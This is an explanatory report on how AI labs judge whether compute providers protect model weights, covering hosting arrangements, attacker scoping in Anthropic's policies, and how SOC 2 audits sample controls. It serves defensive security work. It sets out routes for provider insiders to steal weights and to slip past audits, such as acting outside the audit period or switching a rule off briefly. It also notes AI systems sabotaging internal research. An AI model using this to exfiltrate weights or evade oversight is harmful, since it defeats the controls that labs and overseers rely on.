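# Verifying a Compute Provider's Security Controls When an AI Lab Cannot Inspect Them Directly

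## Where model weights run and why labs depend on other companies' evidence

Verifying a compute provider's security controls means checking whether a company that runs computers for others protects them as well as it claims. Banks and hospitals have had this problem for decades. It is especially awkward for AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, because a model's weights are a file, and anyone who copies the file keeps the copy. Labs train and run most of their models in data centers that other companies own. They usually can't inspect the security controls there themselves, so they rely on evidence gathered by others: auditors' reports, certificates, government authorizations, contract terms, and signed statements from the chips. Whether this evidence is enough to support a public claim that the weights are safe from theft depends first on where they are stored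 and who can access them.

### Weights as an asset

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A fairly short program combines them with a user's input to produce an answer, so anyone who has both the program and the weights can run the model without its developer. The largest models have big weight files. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a February assessment of catastrophic risks from its Claude models, refers to "multi-terabyte" weights, which would still fit on a few ordinary storage drives.

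A thief who copies the weights file leaves the original in place, so the lab may not notice the theft, and it cannot recover the copy if it does. The thief also avoids most of the safeguards around the model, because the software that blocks dangerous requests and logs each user's activity runs on servers and is not part of the file. The copy does include any refusals the lab trained into the weights, but further training can remove them.

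An incident from April 2026 illustrates why stolen weights are harder to contain than unauthorized access to a model. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the security blog rud.is' reading of the company's second such report, contractors at data-labeling vendors obtained an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. The key gave them roughly two weeks of access to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had held back from general release. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody reached the weights. If the contractors had taken the weights instead, Anthropic would have had no key to cancel, and even the same quick response would have come about two weeks after the theft.

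According to the same blog, Anthropic argues that the incentive to steal model weights is growing because other ways of getting a model's capabilities are becoming more difficult. Labs now check their customers more closely and make it harder to train an imitation on a model's answers.

The size of model weights helps defenders because it slows theft over a network. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its sensitive environments. Transferring two terabytes takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but more than eighteen days at ten megabits per second, which is long enough for someone to notice. A network speed limit does not stop a person in the machine room from carrying the weights out on a drive. The lab needs other defenses against provider insiders, meaning employees, contractors or executives of the compute provider who can reach the machines, and the provider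 controls most of those defenses.

### Who controls the building, the network, the machines and the keys

Labs rent compute because data centers that house tens of thousands of specialized AI chips have a large upfront cost and economies of scale favor big operators, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024). Heim, Fist and colleagues want compute providers to have legal obligations for AI security, including helping to prevent model theft, because the providers hold so much of the infrastructure.

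How much a provider controls depends on the arrangement. A lab that builds its own data center controls nearly everything, though it still depends on chipmakers for firmware (the low-level software inside the hardware) and on guards and builders it may not employ. In colocation, the lab rents space and installs its own servers in a locked cage, while a landlord supplies the building, power, cooling and door guards. The landlord's staff can often enter the cage in an emergency, but they have no login on the machines.

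With bare-metal machines, the provider owns the servers as well. The lab shares them with no other customer and installs its own operating system. The provider typically keeps a separate management channel that lets its staff restart a server or reload its firmware remotely. In a general cloud, the provider also runs a hypervisor, a program beneath the customer's operating system that divides one physical machine among several customers. According to an older security paper from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, AWS is responsible for the hardware, software, networking and facilities that run its services, and the customer is responsible for what it puts on them.

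The cloud company has the largest role in a managed service, where it sells access to the lab's model as its own product and, in the fullest version, also runs the model. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study by the FTC, the American competition regulator, calls these products "Model-as-a-Service" and lists Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure catalog as examples.

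| Arrangement | Building | Network | Machine management software | Encryption keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own building | Lab | Lab | Lab, on chipmakers' firmware | Lab |
| Rented space | Landlord | Lab inside the cage, landlord or carriers outside | Lab | Lab |
| Bare-metal machines | Provider | Mostly provider | Provider below the operating system, lab above | Lab, but it uses them on the provider's hardware |
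| General cloud | Provider | Provider, with settings the lab chooses | Provider | Usually the provider's key service, under rules the lab sets |
| Managed service | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider, or a key the provider has permission to use |

These are typical cases, and contracts can change who controls what. The column on keys also calls for some caution. Encryption makes a stolen drive useless to a thief without the key, but a machine cannot ordinarily compute with encrypted numbers. It has to decrypt the weights into memory, where whoever controls the machine may be able to read them. According to the documentation for Bedrock, a customer who adapts a model there can choose to encrypt the result with a key that the customer manages. AWS then creates a standing permission for Bedrock to use that key, since the service has to decrypt the file to run it. Holding the key therefore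 gives a customer some control over use but doesn't put the weights out of the operator's reach. Confidential computing, which runs the workload in hardware-protected memory, is an attempt to close that gap.

### Anthropic's deployment surfaces

Anthropic is the best public example because it publishes an inventory of where it serves its models. In the February report, Anthropic listed Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, on four "surfaces": Bedrock, Vertex, Azure, and "1P", its direct service. Claude Gov, a version for national security work, ran on the AWS Secret Cloud and AWS Top Secret Cloud, where every user needs at least a Secret clearance and must work from inside an accredited network.

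Knowing which cloud a model runs on reveals little about who could copy it, because the operator varies by service and by lab. AWS operates Bedrock entirely, inside its own security boundary. AWS also sells Claude Platform on AWS, but Anthropic operates that service and processes the data outside the AWS boundary. Anthropic's documentation for its coding tool describes the Google Cloud service as Google-operated and Microsoft Foundry, the current Azure route, as Anthropic-operated. Google Cloud says that its platform handles provisioning, scaling, load balancing and failover for Claude. On Azure, Microsoft runs OpenAI's models, as InfoQ (2026) reported, while Anthropic runs Claude.

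AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that Bedrock puts each lab's models in a dedicated deployment account that the lab cannot access. This is meant to keep customers' prompts away from the lab, but it also prevents the lab from checking for itself how Amazon guards the weights.

"1P" doesn't mean that Anthropic owns the building, either. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* describes the company's computing as spread across AWS, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and other providers. Ownership can also be split within a single site. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an investor site's compilation of press reports and so a weaker source, describes a debt deal of roughly $36 billion in which a special-purpose company buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for data centers in several states. In such a deal, the chip owner, building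 owner, machine operator and model developer could be four different firms.

A lab might respond by offering its best released model only through its own service, but its contracts may forbid that. In at least one of the three partnerships that FTC staff examined (Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google each with Anthropic), the developer effectively had to keep the models on its partner's cloud as current as those on its own service, and could not release a new model on its own service first.

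Several of the ten notable controls that Anthropic lists for protecting weights apply to its own people and equipment: a second employee must approve access to the weights, only approved software runs on employees' devices, and only Anthropic-managed devices can log in to systems that contain weights. These are sensible measures against a phished engineer, but they do not bind a technician at a hosting provider such as Amazon or Google. Another control stops anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter. Anthropic uses the cloud's own policy enforcement for this, so the protection depends on how well the provider's software works.

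### Why the lab cannot simply go and look

Providers that refuse to let customers inspect their data centers most often cite the security of their other customers. AWS refuses tours because its data centers host many customers, and letting one in would give a third party physical access to the others' infrastructure. This is hard to argue with, because a lab that demanded an exception would also be demanding one for its rivals, who may rent space in the same hall.

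Keeping a data center's location secret helps protect it. AWS treats its data center locations as strictly confidential and discloses them only to employees and contractors with an approved need to be there. In 2012, even its chief information security officer, Stephen Schmidt, had to ask a vice-president's permission before a visit, according to The Register's *AWS CISO needs permission to visit his data centres* (2012). Schmidt defended AWS's ban on customer visits by saying that "tours are not instructive."

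A data center tour shows a customer only part of a provider's security, though providers also have an interest in saying so. A visitor can see guards, turnstiles and cabinets, but not whether a remote administrator can log in to the machines inside them. A thorough examination takes a long time and needs specialists. Outside auditors check AWS against more than 2,600 requirements over a year, and depending on the program, they interview staff, watch camera feeds, observe entrances and inspect electronic access devices. A lab with five providers would have to do something comparable for each one every year.

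A lab's bargaining power is harder to judge. According to Augment, Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion with AWS over ten years, and a customer of that size can presumably ask for things that a start-up cannot. At least one partnership in the FTC study let the two companies place engineers inside each other's teams. That is far more contact than an ordinary customer gets, though its purpose was technical cooperation, not inspection. But FTC staff warned that spending commitments, exclusivity terms and technical barriers could make it harder for a developer to change clouds, and a lab that can't leave has little leverage. Spreading the work over many providers reduces this dependence, but rud.is reports that Anthropic expects its weights to become harder to protect as new capacity comes online at providers of uneven security maturity.

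Compute providers often compete with the labs they host. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop their own models, and SpaceX owns the lab xAI. A provider therefore has reason to keep a competitor's engineers away from its chips and the layout of its halls, and the lab has reason to worry about what the provider's staff could learn from the weights. Some of this learning is legal. FTC staff found that several partnership agreements gave the cloud partner access to some of the developer's core technology, in certain cases with rights to test or sell it. One cloud company's internal documents described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said publicly that if OpenAI vanished, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation." The FTC study covers documents up to September 2024, and the terms may have changed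 since. A lab that worries about provider insiders must first work out which of them already have permission to access its technology.

### The company examined, the examiner and the reader

A lab that cannot inspect its compute provider relies on the conclusions of an outside examiner, usually an accounting or certification firm. The provider gives the examiner access to its facilities and records. The examiner then tests the provider's controls (the measures meant to prevent, detect or correct a security failure) and reports a conclusion. AWS, for example, distributes its auditor's SOC reports through an online portal to customers who will never see its data centers. These include reports on SOC 2, the American accountants' standard examination of a service company's security.

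This solves the secrecy problem, since one examiner bound to confidentiality inspects the controls on behalf of thousands of customers. But it leaves a lab that reads the examiner's report in a weak position. The provider normally hires and pays the examiner, and the two agree on what the examination will cover. The lab does not see the testing and mostly cannot tell whether it was done carefully. When the lab then tells the public that its weights are secure, its own readers are even further removed from the evidence.

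How much a lab can rely on an examination also depends on what kind of conclusion the examiner reached. Suppose a provider requires two people to approve any access to the machines that hold the weights. An examiner can confirm that this control exists by reading the policy and checking that the setting is on that day. To confirm that the control worked over time, the examiner might draw twenty-five access requests from the past year and check each for two approvals. Neither result establishes that the rule would stop a given attacker. Two administrators might collude, or one might have a maintenance login that bypasses the approval system, and all twenty-five requests could show two approvals even though the weights had been stolen.

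A control can exist without working, as happened at Anthropic itself. The company had classifiers that block dangerous biology requests, but according to rud.is, all the traffic from its human-feedback vendors ran without them from May 2025 to April 2026. That traffic included about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Throughout that period, Anthropic could have truthfully told an examiner that it had such classifiers.

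Labs most need help judging whether a provider's controls would stop an attacker, which depends on who the attacker is. RAND's security levels for protecting weights grade defenses by how strong an attacker they should stop. AWS makes a claim of this sort about insiders. It describes independent teams for access control and access monitoring, multi-party approvals, and encryption of network, memory and storage, all meant to ensure that "no individual or group could subvert important security controls." If true, that would settle most of a lab's worries about provider insiders. But this is AWS's description of its own design, and AWS says its auditor validates the "presence and operation of controls," which is less than showing that nobody could subvert them.

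## Deciding which attackers the claim must cover

Security controls work against some attackers and fail against others. Cameras in a server hall will probably catch a technician who pulls out a drive, but they are little use against a vice-president who can have the footage deleted. An auditor can confirm that the cameras are recording, but whether that is reassuring depends on whom the lab is worried about. The lab therefore has to name its attackers before anyone can judge its provider's controls.

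AWS avoids choosing which attackers to cover by aiming for controls that "no individual or group" could subvert. A claim that covers everyone is very hard to test. Labs usually promise protection against fewer attackers, which is easier to check if readers can tell who is included. That can be hard to determine. In November 2025, Anthropic staff argued publicly with a critic over whether the company's promise covered executives at Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

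### RAND's five levels

A common way to specify an attacker is to use a category from RAND, an American research institute. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, sets out five security levels and ties each to the strongest attacker that the defenses would probably stop.

| Level | Attacker the defenses should probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort |
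| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level hacking organizations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organizations |

Attackers are much more capable at each successive level. RAND described the SL3 attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million to spend, and the SL5 attacker as a thousand people with years and up to $1 billion.

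Labs have used the scale ever since. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) lists the RAND report among the guidance that the company's security should follow "where appropriate." Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets SL4 as the rough target for models much more dangerous than today's. Another group has drafted a standard for SL5.

The scale ranks attackers mostly by skill and money. An executive at a compute provider needs little of either, because the machines are already in the company's building. SL3 covers insiders, but RAND did not specify whether that includes the provider's insiders or only the lab's. A commenter in the November 2025 argument searched the RAND report for "insider" and found one passage that describes insider threats as "(e.g., company employees)". Almost every other passage mentioned only employees. The "e.g." leaves open whether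 a provider's staff count, so a lab that claims SL3 hasn't said whether it means to defend against them.

### What Anthropic promised in May 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary public framework for managing catastrophic risks. The policy's third tier of protections, ASL-3, does not correspond to RAND's SL3 despite the similar name. Version 2.2 required ASL-3 security for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. With ASL-3 security, Anthropic aimed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights."

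Anthropic then listed the attackers in scope: hacktivists, criminal hackers, organized cybercrime groups, terrorist organizations, "corporate espionage teams," "internal employees," and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded state programs that specifically target Anthropic, along with about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can develop attacks that exploit previously unknown software flaws.

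A footnote to "internal employees" limited the promise to "basic" insiders, excluding "sophisticated" ones and any insider whom a state had compromised. "Sophisticated" is a misleading word here because the definition depends on access, not skill. It covers any insider who has standing access to the machines that handle the weights or who can request temporary access. A technician with access to one of those machines would therefore be excluded regardless of skill, though it is unclear whether the technician would count as an insider at all, because Anthropic did not define "insider."

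The exclusion was new. Until May 14, 2025, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." It justified the change by arguing that theft was not the main danger from models at this level. In its view, a weapons catastrophe would more likely involve many people getting access to an unguarded model, and that was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) than through theft. The "relatively small number of employees" who could steal the weights did not change the risk much. Anthropic also argued that the danger from automated research came mainly from AI systems sabotaging work inside the company, which requires no theft.

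In another clause, Anthropic required itself to document how every relevant model would meet the standard, even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. The clause applied to rented data centers, so moving the weights to Amazon did not relax the standard, but it did not specify which of Amazon's people the standard was meant to stop.

### The argument over Amazon, Google and Microsoft

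Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought the answer was fairly clear and that Anthropic was breaking its word. In Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Anthropic promised to withstand corporate espionage teams and made no exception for teams at the companies that host its models.
2. Claude is available in many Amazon and Google cloud regions, and Microsoft had just been added, so the weights probably sit in many ordinary data centers without unusual precautions.
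3. A senior executive at one of these companies could give a team almost unlimited physical access to the machines, for instance by altering access logs or diverting a new copy of the model to a different server.
4. A competent team with that much access could extract the weights from a running machine without too much difficulty.

Habryka doubted that Anthropic had camera feeds or tamper-proof logs from these sites, and argued that even if it did, it could hardly confirm that the cameras were pointing at the right machines. For the last step of his argument, he relied partly on Anthropic's paper on confidential inference, which is confidential computing for running models. Most of the protections the paper recommends were not standard practice in data centers.

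Habryka's complaint was more about honesty than danger, because Anthropic's written commitment seemed not to match what the company was doing. He did not think hosting Claude this way was especially reckless, and wrote that he wasn't even sure whether good security at Anthropic was good for the world.

Habryka's case is stronger on what Anthropic wrote than on what would happen in a data center. He inferred the hosting arrangements from lists of cloud regions and had not seen Anthropic's contracts. He also did not show that large cloud companies' controls against their own staff would fail. An executive could plausibly override those controls, since the weights have to be readable somewhere while the model runs, but that possibility doesn't establish a breach.

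Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments and that "cloud environments are no different." He wrote that it had made no exceptions and that he could not discuss particular partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that no provider could extract the weights, even with a senior executive's backing. If so, he would agree that Anthropic was keeping its commitment. According to Habryka, Clinton later answered that the May 2025 exclusion of sophisticated insiders dealt with the concern.

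Habryka asked which attackers the standard is supposed to stop, but Clinton's first reply is about where it applies. Anthropic could apply ASL-3 in full at every Amazon data center without promising that it would stop Amazon's executives.

Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, wrote that the threat was out of scope and that the May update made this clear. He also thought it was unlikely, because he doubted that these companies had teams with executive backing whose job was to steal from partners, and he didn't expect executives to approve such theft until AI was far more capable.

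Habryka guessed that there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had an espionage team capable of the job, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within the next year. These are one person's estimates with no data behind them, and the second is hard to check because a quiet theft would leave no public trace. Someone who says 6% and someone who says "unlikely" aren't very far apart, and most of the disagreement was about what Anthropic had written.

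Habryka and Karnofsky disagreed more about how many people the exclusion covered. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's reading counted 2,000 to 3,000 people as "sophisticated insiders", and said that he and the people he had asked would have expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky answered that people inside Anthropic would outnumber those outside it, and that he did not think thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights. Habryka replied that what mattered was who could get to the machines, not who was authorized, since a thief by definition does something unauthorized.

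Habryka and Karnofsky were counting different groups, and neither had a count. The footnote refers to access to *systems that process* the weights, which favors Habryka's way of counting. Karnofsky later acknowledged that he had been thinking of people authorized to access the weights themselves, and that even after asking around he wasn't sure why the footnote was worded as it was. He then described the scope differently. He understood the attackers Anthropic promised to resist to include partner employees who could physically reach the machines but had no authorized access to the weights. He had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against them, but said that this wasn't his call and that he didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls.

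### Which reading fits the text

By the end of the discussion there were three readings of the same footnote, and they put a provider's people in different places.

| Person | Insiders are only Anthropic's own people | Insiders are anyone who can reach the systems | Sophisticated insiders are people authorized to access the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic engineer with access to the weights | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
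| Provider technician who can touch the servers | Covered | Excluded | Covered |
| Provider executive who can order a technician to act | Probably covered | Excluded | Unclear |
| Criminal gang with no inside help | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Anthropic's lists define "corporate espionage teams" by whom they work for and "sophisticated insiders" by what they can reach. A team of Amazon employees sent into an Amazon data center could fit both descriptions, and Anthropic gave no rule for which takes precedence.

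The surrounding text favors Habryka's reading that "insiders" means Anthropic's own people. The footnote is attached to the words "internal employees." The explanation for the May change refers to a "relatively small number of employees," which is an odd way to describe the data center workforces of three of the world's largest companies. The clause on partners' environments would also mean much less if the standard stopped covering attacks by anyone working in those environments as soon as the weights arrived.

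Karnofsky had reasons for reading "insider" more broadly. He had looked up "insider risk", and the definition used by CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, seemed to support him. He argued that people with authorized access pose similar problems whoever employs them, and that a company has its own reasons to keep that group small and well vetted. This is sensible, but the point about vetting is weaker for a compute provider, because the lab doesn't choose Amazon's technicians. Anthropic has had trouble with vetting by other companies before. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that outside vendors vetted the human-feedback contractors involved, and that many of those vendors had no screening that could stop even less sophisticated would-be weapon makers. The comparison is loose, since those contractors could talk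 to the models but couldn't reach the weights, but in both cases the lab depends on how well another company vets its people.

Anthropic might have had a better argument for leaving out Amazon, Google and Microsoft under its other exclusion, which covers about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. All three are rich enough to qualify. Habryka rejected this argument, partly because stealing from one's own data center requires no new software flaw. But Anthropic defined the group by what its members are capable of, whatever method they use. It excluded them because a stolen model would add little to the harm they could do, and that reason also fits a company that already builds its own models. Habryka also objected that if these three count, so do many others, and the total would be hard to keep near ten. He may be right, but there is no way to check because Anthropic named none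 of the groups.

Version 2.2 is therefore best read as covering a provider's technicians and probably its executives. The discussion did not answer the separate question of whether Anthropic *failed* to protect the weights from them. This reading also may not govern. Under another footnote in Anthropic's policy, the company resolves unintentional ambiguities by following the judgment of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the person in charge of carrying out the policy. Anthropic can therefore interpret the promise after an outsider has relied on it.

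Karnofsky's best point was about what the policy should cover. At this level of capability, he worried mainly about terrorists acting alone or in small groups, a group that would not include an Amazon executive with a copy of Claude. Habryka agreed that it would be fine to exclude major American competitors if Anthropic said so plainly. He suggested an explicit exception for large compute providers or, failing that, replacing the word "insider," or at least defining it. Karnofsky said he would push for the next version to be clearer.

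### How the scope changed in 2026

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic completely rewrote the policy as version 3.0. Its Risk Report that month restated the ASL-3 scope, which still included corporate espionage among the attackers to stop. The report excluded from that scope "sophisticated insiders, or insiders who have persistent access to systems that process model weights." This wording suggests two groups, but a footnote on the next page defined sophisticated insiders to include those with persistent access. Anthropic also listed physical attacks and cloud infrastructure compromise among the main routes it had studied for reaching the weights. It still did not say whether a provider's technician counted as an insider.

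Anthropic's reason for excluding sophisticated insiders changed. In May 2025 it argued that the risk did not warrant defending against them. In February 2026 it wrote that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved." Both statements can be true, but they call for different responses. The first depends on how much harm a theft would do, which a customer or regulator can dispute. The second means the lab has a security gap, which will get worse as models become more capable.

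Four revisions followed between April and July. According to the change log in Anthropic's version 3.4, they covered topics such as the threshold for automated research, the choice of outside reviewers and the timing of Risk Reports. None addressed who counts as an insider, and version 3.4 contains none of Habryka's three suggested fixes. It doesn't define "insider" or mention provider staff. One passage about monitoring does extend the term to AI, referring to insiders as "humans as well as AI systems themselves."

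Version 3.4 is also harder to use as a list of promises. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following the recommendations alone. For models that could help individuals or small groups to make known chemical or biological weapons, it plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, and it recommends precautions against opportunistic theft. The more demanding attackers appear mainly among the recommendations:

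- If a model could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind, a developer should be able to argue that even well-resourced groups would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. This would probably mean security at around RAND's SL4.
- If a model could automate AI research, the argument should also cover teams backed by the most powerful states, again at around SL4. It should extend to malicious insiders with the highest level of access, which would probably require restraining employees and contractors "up to and including the company's CEO."

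The chief executive in that passage is the lab's own. It is unclear from the text whether a provider's executive belongs among the insiders with the highest access or is a well-resourced outsider. Anthropic also recommends that companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime need not treat each other as threats to their model weights, which could exclude some providers from the list of attackers. This is reasonable for labs that only compete, but harder to accept when one of them, such as Google, also runs the machines that hold a rival's weights.

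The second Risk Report followed on August 14. As rud.is summarizes it, the ASL-3 protections are still meant for cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate espionage, and still exclude sophisticated insiders and states that use new chains of unknown flaws. Anthropic added that no leading AI developer, itself included, currently meets that higher standard, which is a franker admission than the one in February. But more than a year after the May 2025 change, these documents still don't make clear whether the protections are meant to cover an Amazon technician.

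### Writing an attacker list

A lab can avoid most of this by defining the attackers on its list by their access and authority instead of by labels. An executive who never enters a server hall still counts as a provider insider, because executives can reach the machines through their staff.

1. For each site, list everyone outside the lab who could get at the weights, by what they can do: touch a running server, log in beneath the lab's operating system, use the decryption key, or give orders to someone who can. Include the landlord's guards and the provider's contractors.
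2. Decide separately about a technician acting alone, several employees acting together, and an executive using the company's authority. Two-person approval may stop the lone technician, but an executive may be able to change the rule. Mark each case as covered or not.
3. Add the outside attackers, using a RAND level if it fits. Treat a criminal who has stolen a provider employee's login as an outsider. Otherwise a gang could put itself out of scope by tricking one technician.
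4. State which entry wins when someone fits two of them. A provider's espionage team is the obvious case.
5. Give a reason for every exclusion. "The theft would do little harm," "we cannot stop this yet" and "we rely on the contract and the criminal law" are all respectable reasons, but a reader will want to challenge them in different ways.
6. Give the list and a few invented cases to people who did not write it. If they disagree about who is covered, rewrite it.
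7. Date the list, and review it whenever the lab adds a provider or trains a much more capable model.

The entry for a hosting company might read: "We aim to stop theft by any single employee or contractor of the host, including one with physical access to running servers. We do not claim to stop a theft that the host's executives organize, and rely on our contract and the law to deter it." Publishing this would tell a thief very little, and an auditor could use the first sentence to start planning tests.

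## How an auditor examines a provider's controls

Once a lab has listed its attackers, it can look for evidence that the provider's controls would stop them. Large American providers usually offer a SOC 2 report first. A firm of certified public accountants writes the report under standards from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA). Accountants call this work "attestation," but it is unrelated to remote attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the software it is running.

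According to *The Compliance Atlas* (2026), a guide to the SOC 2 process, the provider chooses the criteria, defines the period and describes the system, and the auditor gives an opinion within those limits. A SOC 2 report can therefore be accurate and still not cover the machines that hold a lab's weights.

### The provider chooses the scope

The provider's management first chooses which system the auditor will examine. A system is the machines, software, people and procedures that deliver a particular service. *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* notes that a SOC 2 examination generally covers one or more systems, while a cybersecurity examination generally covers a whole company. A cloud company could therefore include its storage service in a SOC 2 examination and leave out its new AI cluster. If the company rents its building, management also decides whether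 the auditor tests the landlord's controls (the inclusive method) or the report only names the landlord (the carve-out method).

Management then picks from five categories of criteria. As Tevora's *SOC 2 Updates* (2026) explains, security is the base of every examination, and the company can add the others to suit its services and customers:

- **Security:** protection against unauthorized access and damage.
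- **Availability:** whether the service is up when customers need it.
- **Processing integrity:** whether the system processes data completely and accurately.
- **Confidentiality:** protection of sensitive information.
- **Privacy:** handling of personal data.

Under the distinction in Moss Adams' *Demystify SOC 2* (2023), model weights belong in the confidentiality category because they are sensitive but not personal. The security category also protects them, but a lab should prefer a report that covers both categories. The lab should also check that its contract designates the weights as confidential, because the confidentiality criteria apply to information the provider has agreed to treat as confidential.

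The criteria are broad. One of the security criteria requires a company to restrict physical access to data centers and other sensitive places to authorized personnel, but it doesn't specify how many people may be authorized or whether one of them may enter alone. Under each criterion, the AICPA lists "points of focus," more detailed matters for the company and its auditor to consider. The 2022 revision added points on keeping a hardware inventory, cutting off access for people who leave, and preventing staff from approving their own changes.

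The accounting firm Forvis Mazars (2024) points out that the revision left the criteria unchanged, so Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* goes too far in calling the changes "new control requirements." According to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, a company's controls must materially meet the criteria but don't have to address every point of focus. Two providers can therefore satisfy the same criterion even though a lone technician could steal a drive much more easily from one than from the other.

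### The provider describes its system and vouches for it

Management next writes a description of the system and its controls, and signs a statement about them called an assertion. In the fuller type of report, management asserts that the description presents the system as the company designed and implemented it, that the controls were suitably designed, and that they operated effectively throughout the period. The auditor tests that assertion.

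The provider partly sets the standard for whether its controls are "suitably designed" and work "effectively." The controls have to give reasonable assurance that the provider achieved its "service commitments and system requirements," judged against the criteria. A service commitment is a promise to customers, for example in a contract or a published policy. Suppose a provider has promised only to keep unauthorized people out of its server halls. An authorized technician could walk in and copy the weights without breaking that promise, and an auditor could still find that every door control worked. A promise that no single employee can read a customer's memory would give the auditor something much more useful to test. A lab should therefore check the commitments in the report against its own list of attackers.

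Executives of the provider sign the assertion. If the lab has put those executives on its attacker list, it is relying on possible attackers to decide what the auditor examines. The auditor can challenge a misleading description but will find it hard to notice a management channel that nobody has mentioned.

### Design on a date and operation over a period

A Type 1 report covers the description and design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls operated over a period, and it lists the auditor's tests and their results. The period runs from three to twelve months, according to the compliance vendor Nexurion's *SOC 2 Type 1 & 2*.

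For a two-person approval rule, a Type 1 auditor would check that the rule existed on, say, June 30 and that it would help meet the criteria if people followed it. A Type 2 auditor would also check whether people had followed it over the year ending on that date. A lab should normally ask for a Type 2 report, but a provider that opened a hall two months ago doesn't have a year of records to test and may only be able to offer a Type 1 report at first.

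### How the auditor tests

Auditors have four main ways to test a control, and they usually combine them.

| Test | Example at a data center | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Ask the access team how approval works | Staff may describe the policy instead of what they do |
| Observation | Watch a guard check badges at the door | Guards may be more careful with an auditor present |
| Inspection | Read an access request and look for two approvals | The second approver may have clicked without looking |
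| Re-performance | Repeat the provider's check of current staff against active accounts | The list of accounts may be incomplete |

Inquiry alone is not enough to show that a control operated. After questioning the team that manages access, the auditor also needs to check a sample of records drawn from a complete list. The provider usually produces that list from its own systems. Because events missing from the list can't be sampled, a careful auditor watches someone run the query or compares the total with another source.

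Software enforces many of a cloud provider's controls, and these need less repeated testing. If a program refuses every login that lacks two approvals, testing it a hundred times adds little to testing it once. The auditor may examine the setting and one or two cases, then turn to the controls over who can change the setting. This is sensible, but it makes the control depend heavily on the people who can change the setting. If an administrator turned the rule off for ten minutes and then back on, the setting would still look correct on the day of the test. The auditor would have to find the change in a log that the administrator could not edit.

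### What a clean sample shows

When people carry out a control many times a year, auditors usually test a sample of those instances. The standards leave the sample size to the auditor's judgment, and 25 is a common choice for frequent controls.

Suppose a control fails in a fraction *p* of cases and an auditor picks *n* cases at random from a long list. The control worked in each picked case with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that the sample contains no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 5% failure rate and a sample of 25, the auditor would miss the problem about 28% of the time (0.95^25).

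| True failure rate | Sample of 25 misses every failure | Sample of 60 misses every failure | Sample of 300 misses every failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 5% | Less than 0.1% |
| 1% | 78% | 55% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 94% | 74% |

The same arithmetic shows roughly which failure rates a clean sample can rule out. If a control failed 11% of the time, 25 random cases would all look fine only about once in twenty tries. An auditor who finds no failures in 25 cases can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below about 11%. With 60 cases, the limit falls to about 5%, which is still far from showing that the control always works.

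Controls that operate rarely need a different calculation, because the auditor can examine much of the record. For example, a provider might be meant to review everyone's access once a quarter. If it skipped one of the year's four reviews and the auditor checked two quarters at random, the auditor would have an even chance of missing the gap. Checking all four would reveal it and take little extra work.

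### Why sampling suits mistakes better than theft

Sampling works reasonably well for honest mistakes because they tend to recur. If a team keeps forgetting to remove the accounts of people who have left, the auditor has many chances to catch an example. A low failure rate is also reassuring for such mistakes, because a forgotten account is dangerous only if someone finds and uses it before the company closes it, and other controls may stop that person.

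A thief needs the control to fail only once and can choose when it fails. If a provider handles 10,000 access requests a year and one of them is part of a theft, a random sample of 25 has a 0.25% chance of including it, and a sample of 60 has a 0.6% chance. The auditor would have to read 5,000 requests to have an even chance of picking it.

Even if an auditor's sample includes a malicious access request, the auditor might not detect it, because colluding administrators would both have approved it. A thief with a maintenance login might leave no request to sample. A patient insider could also learn which dates the report covers and wait until that period ended, or act at a site the auditor didn't visit.

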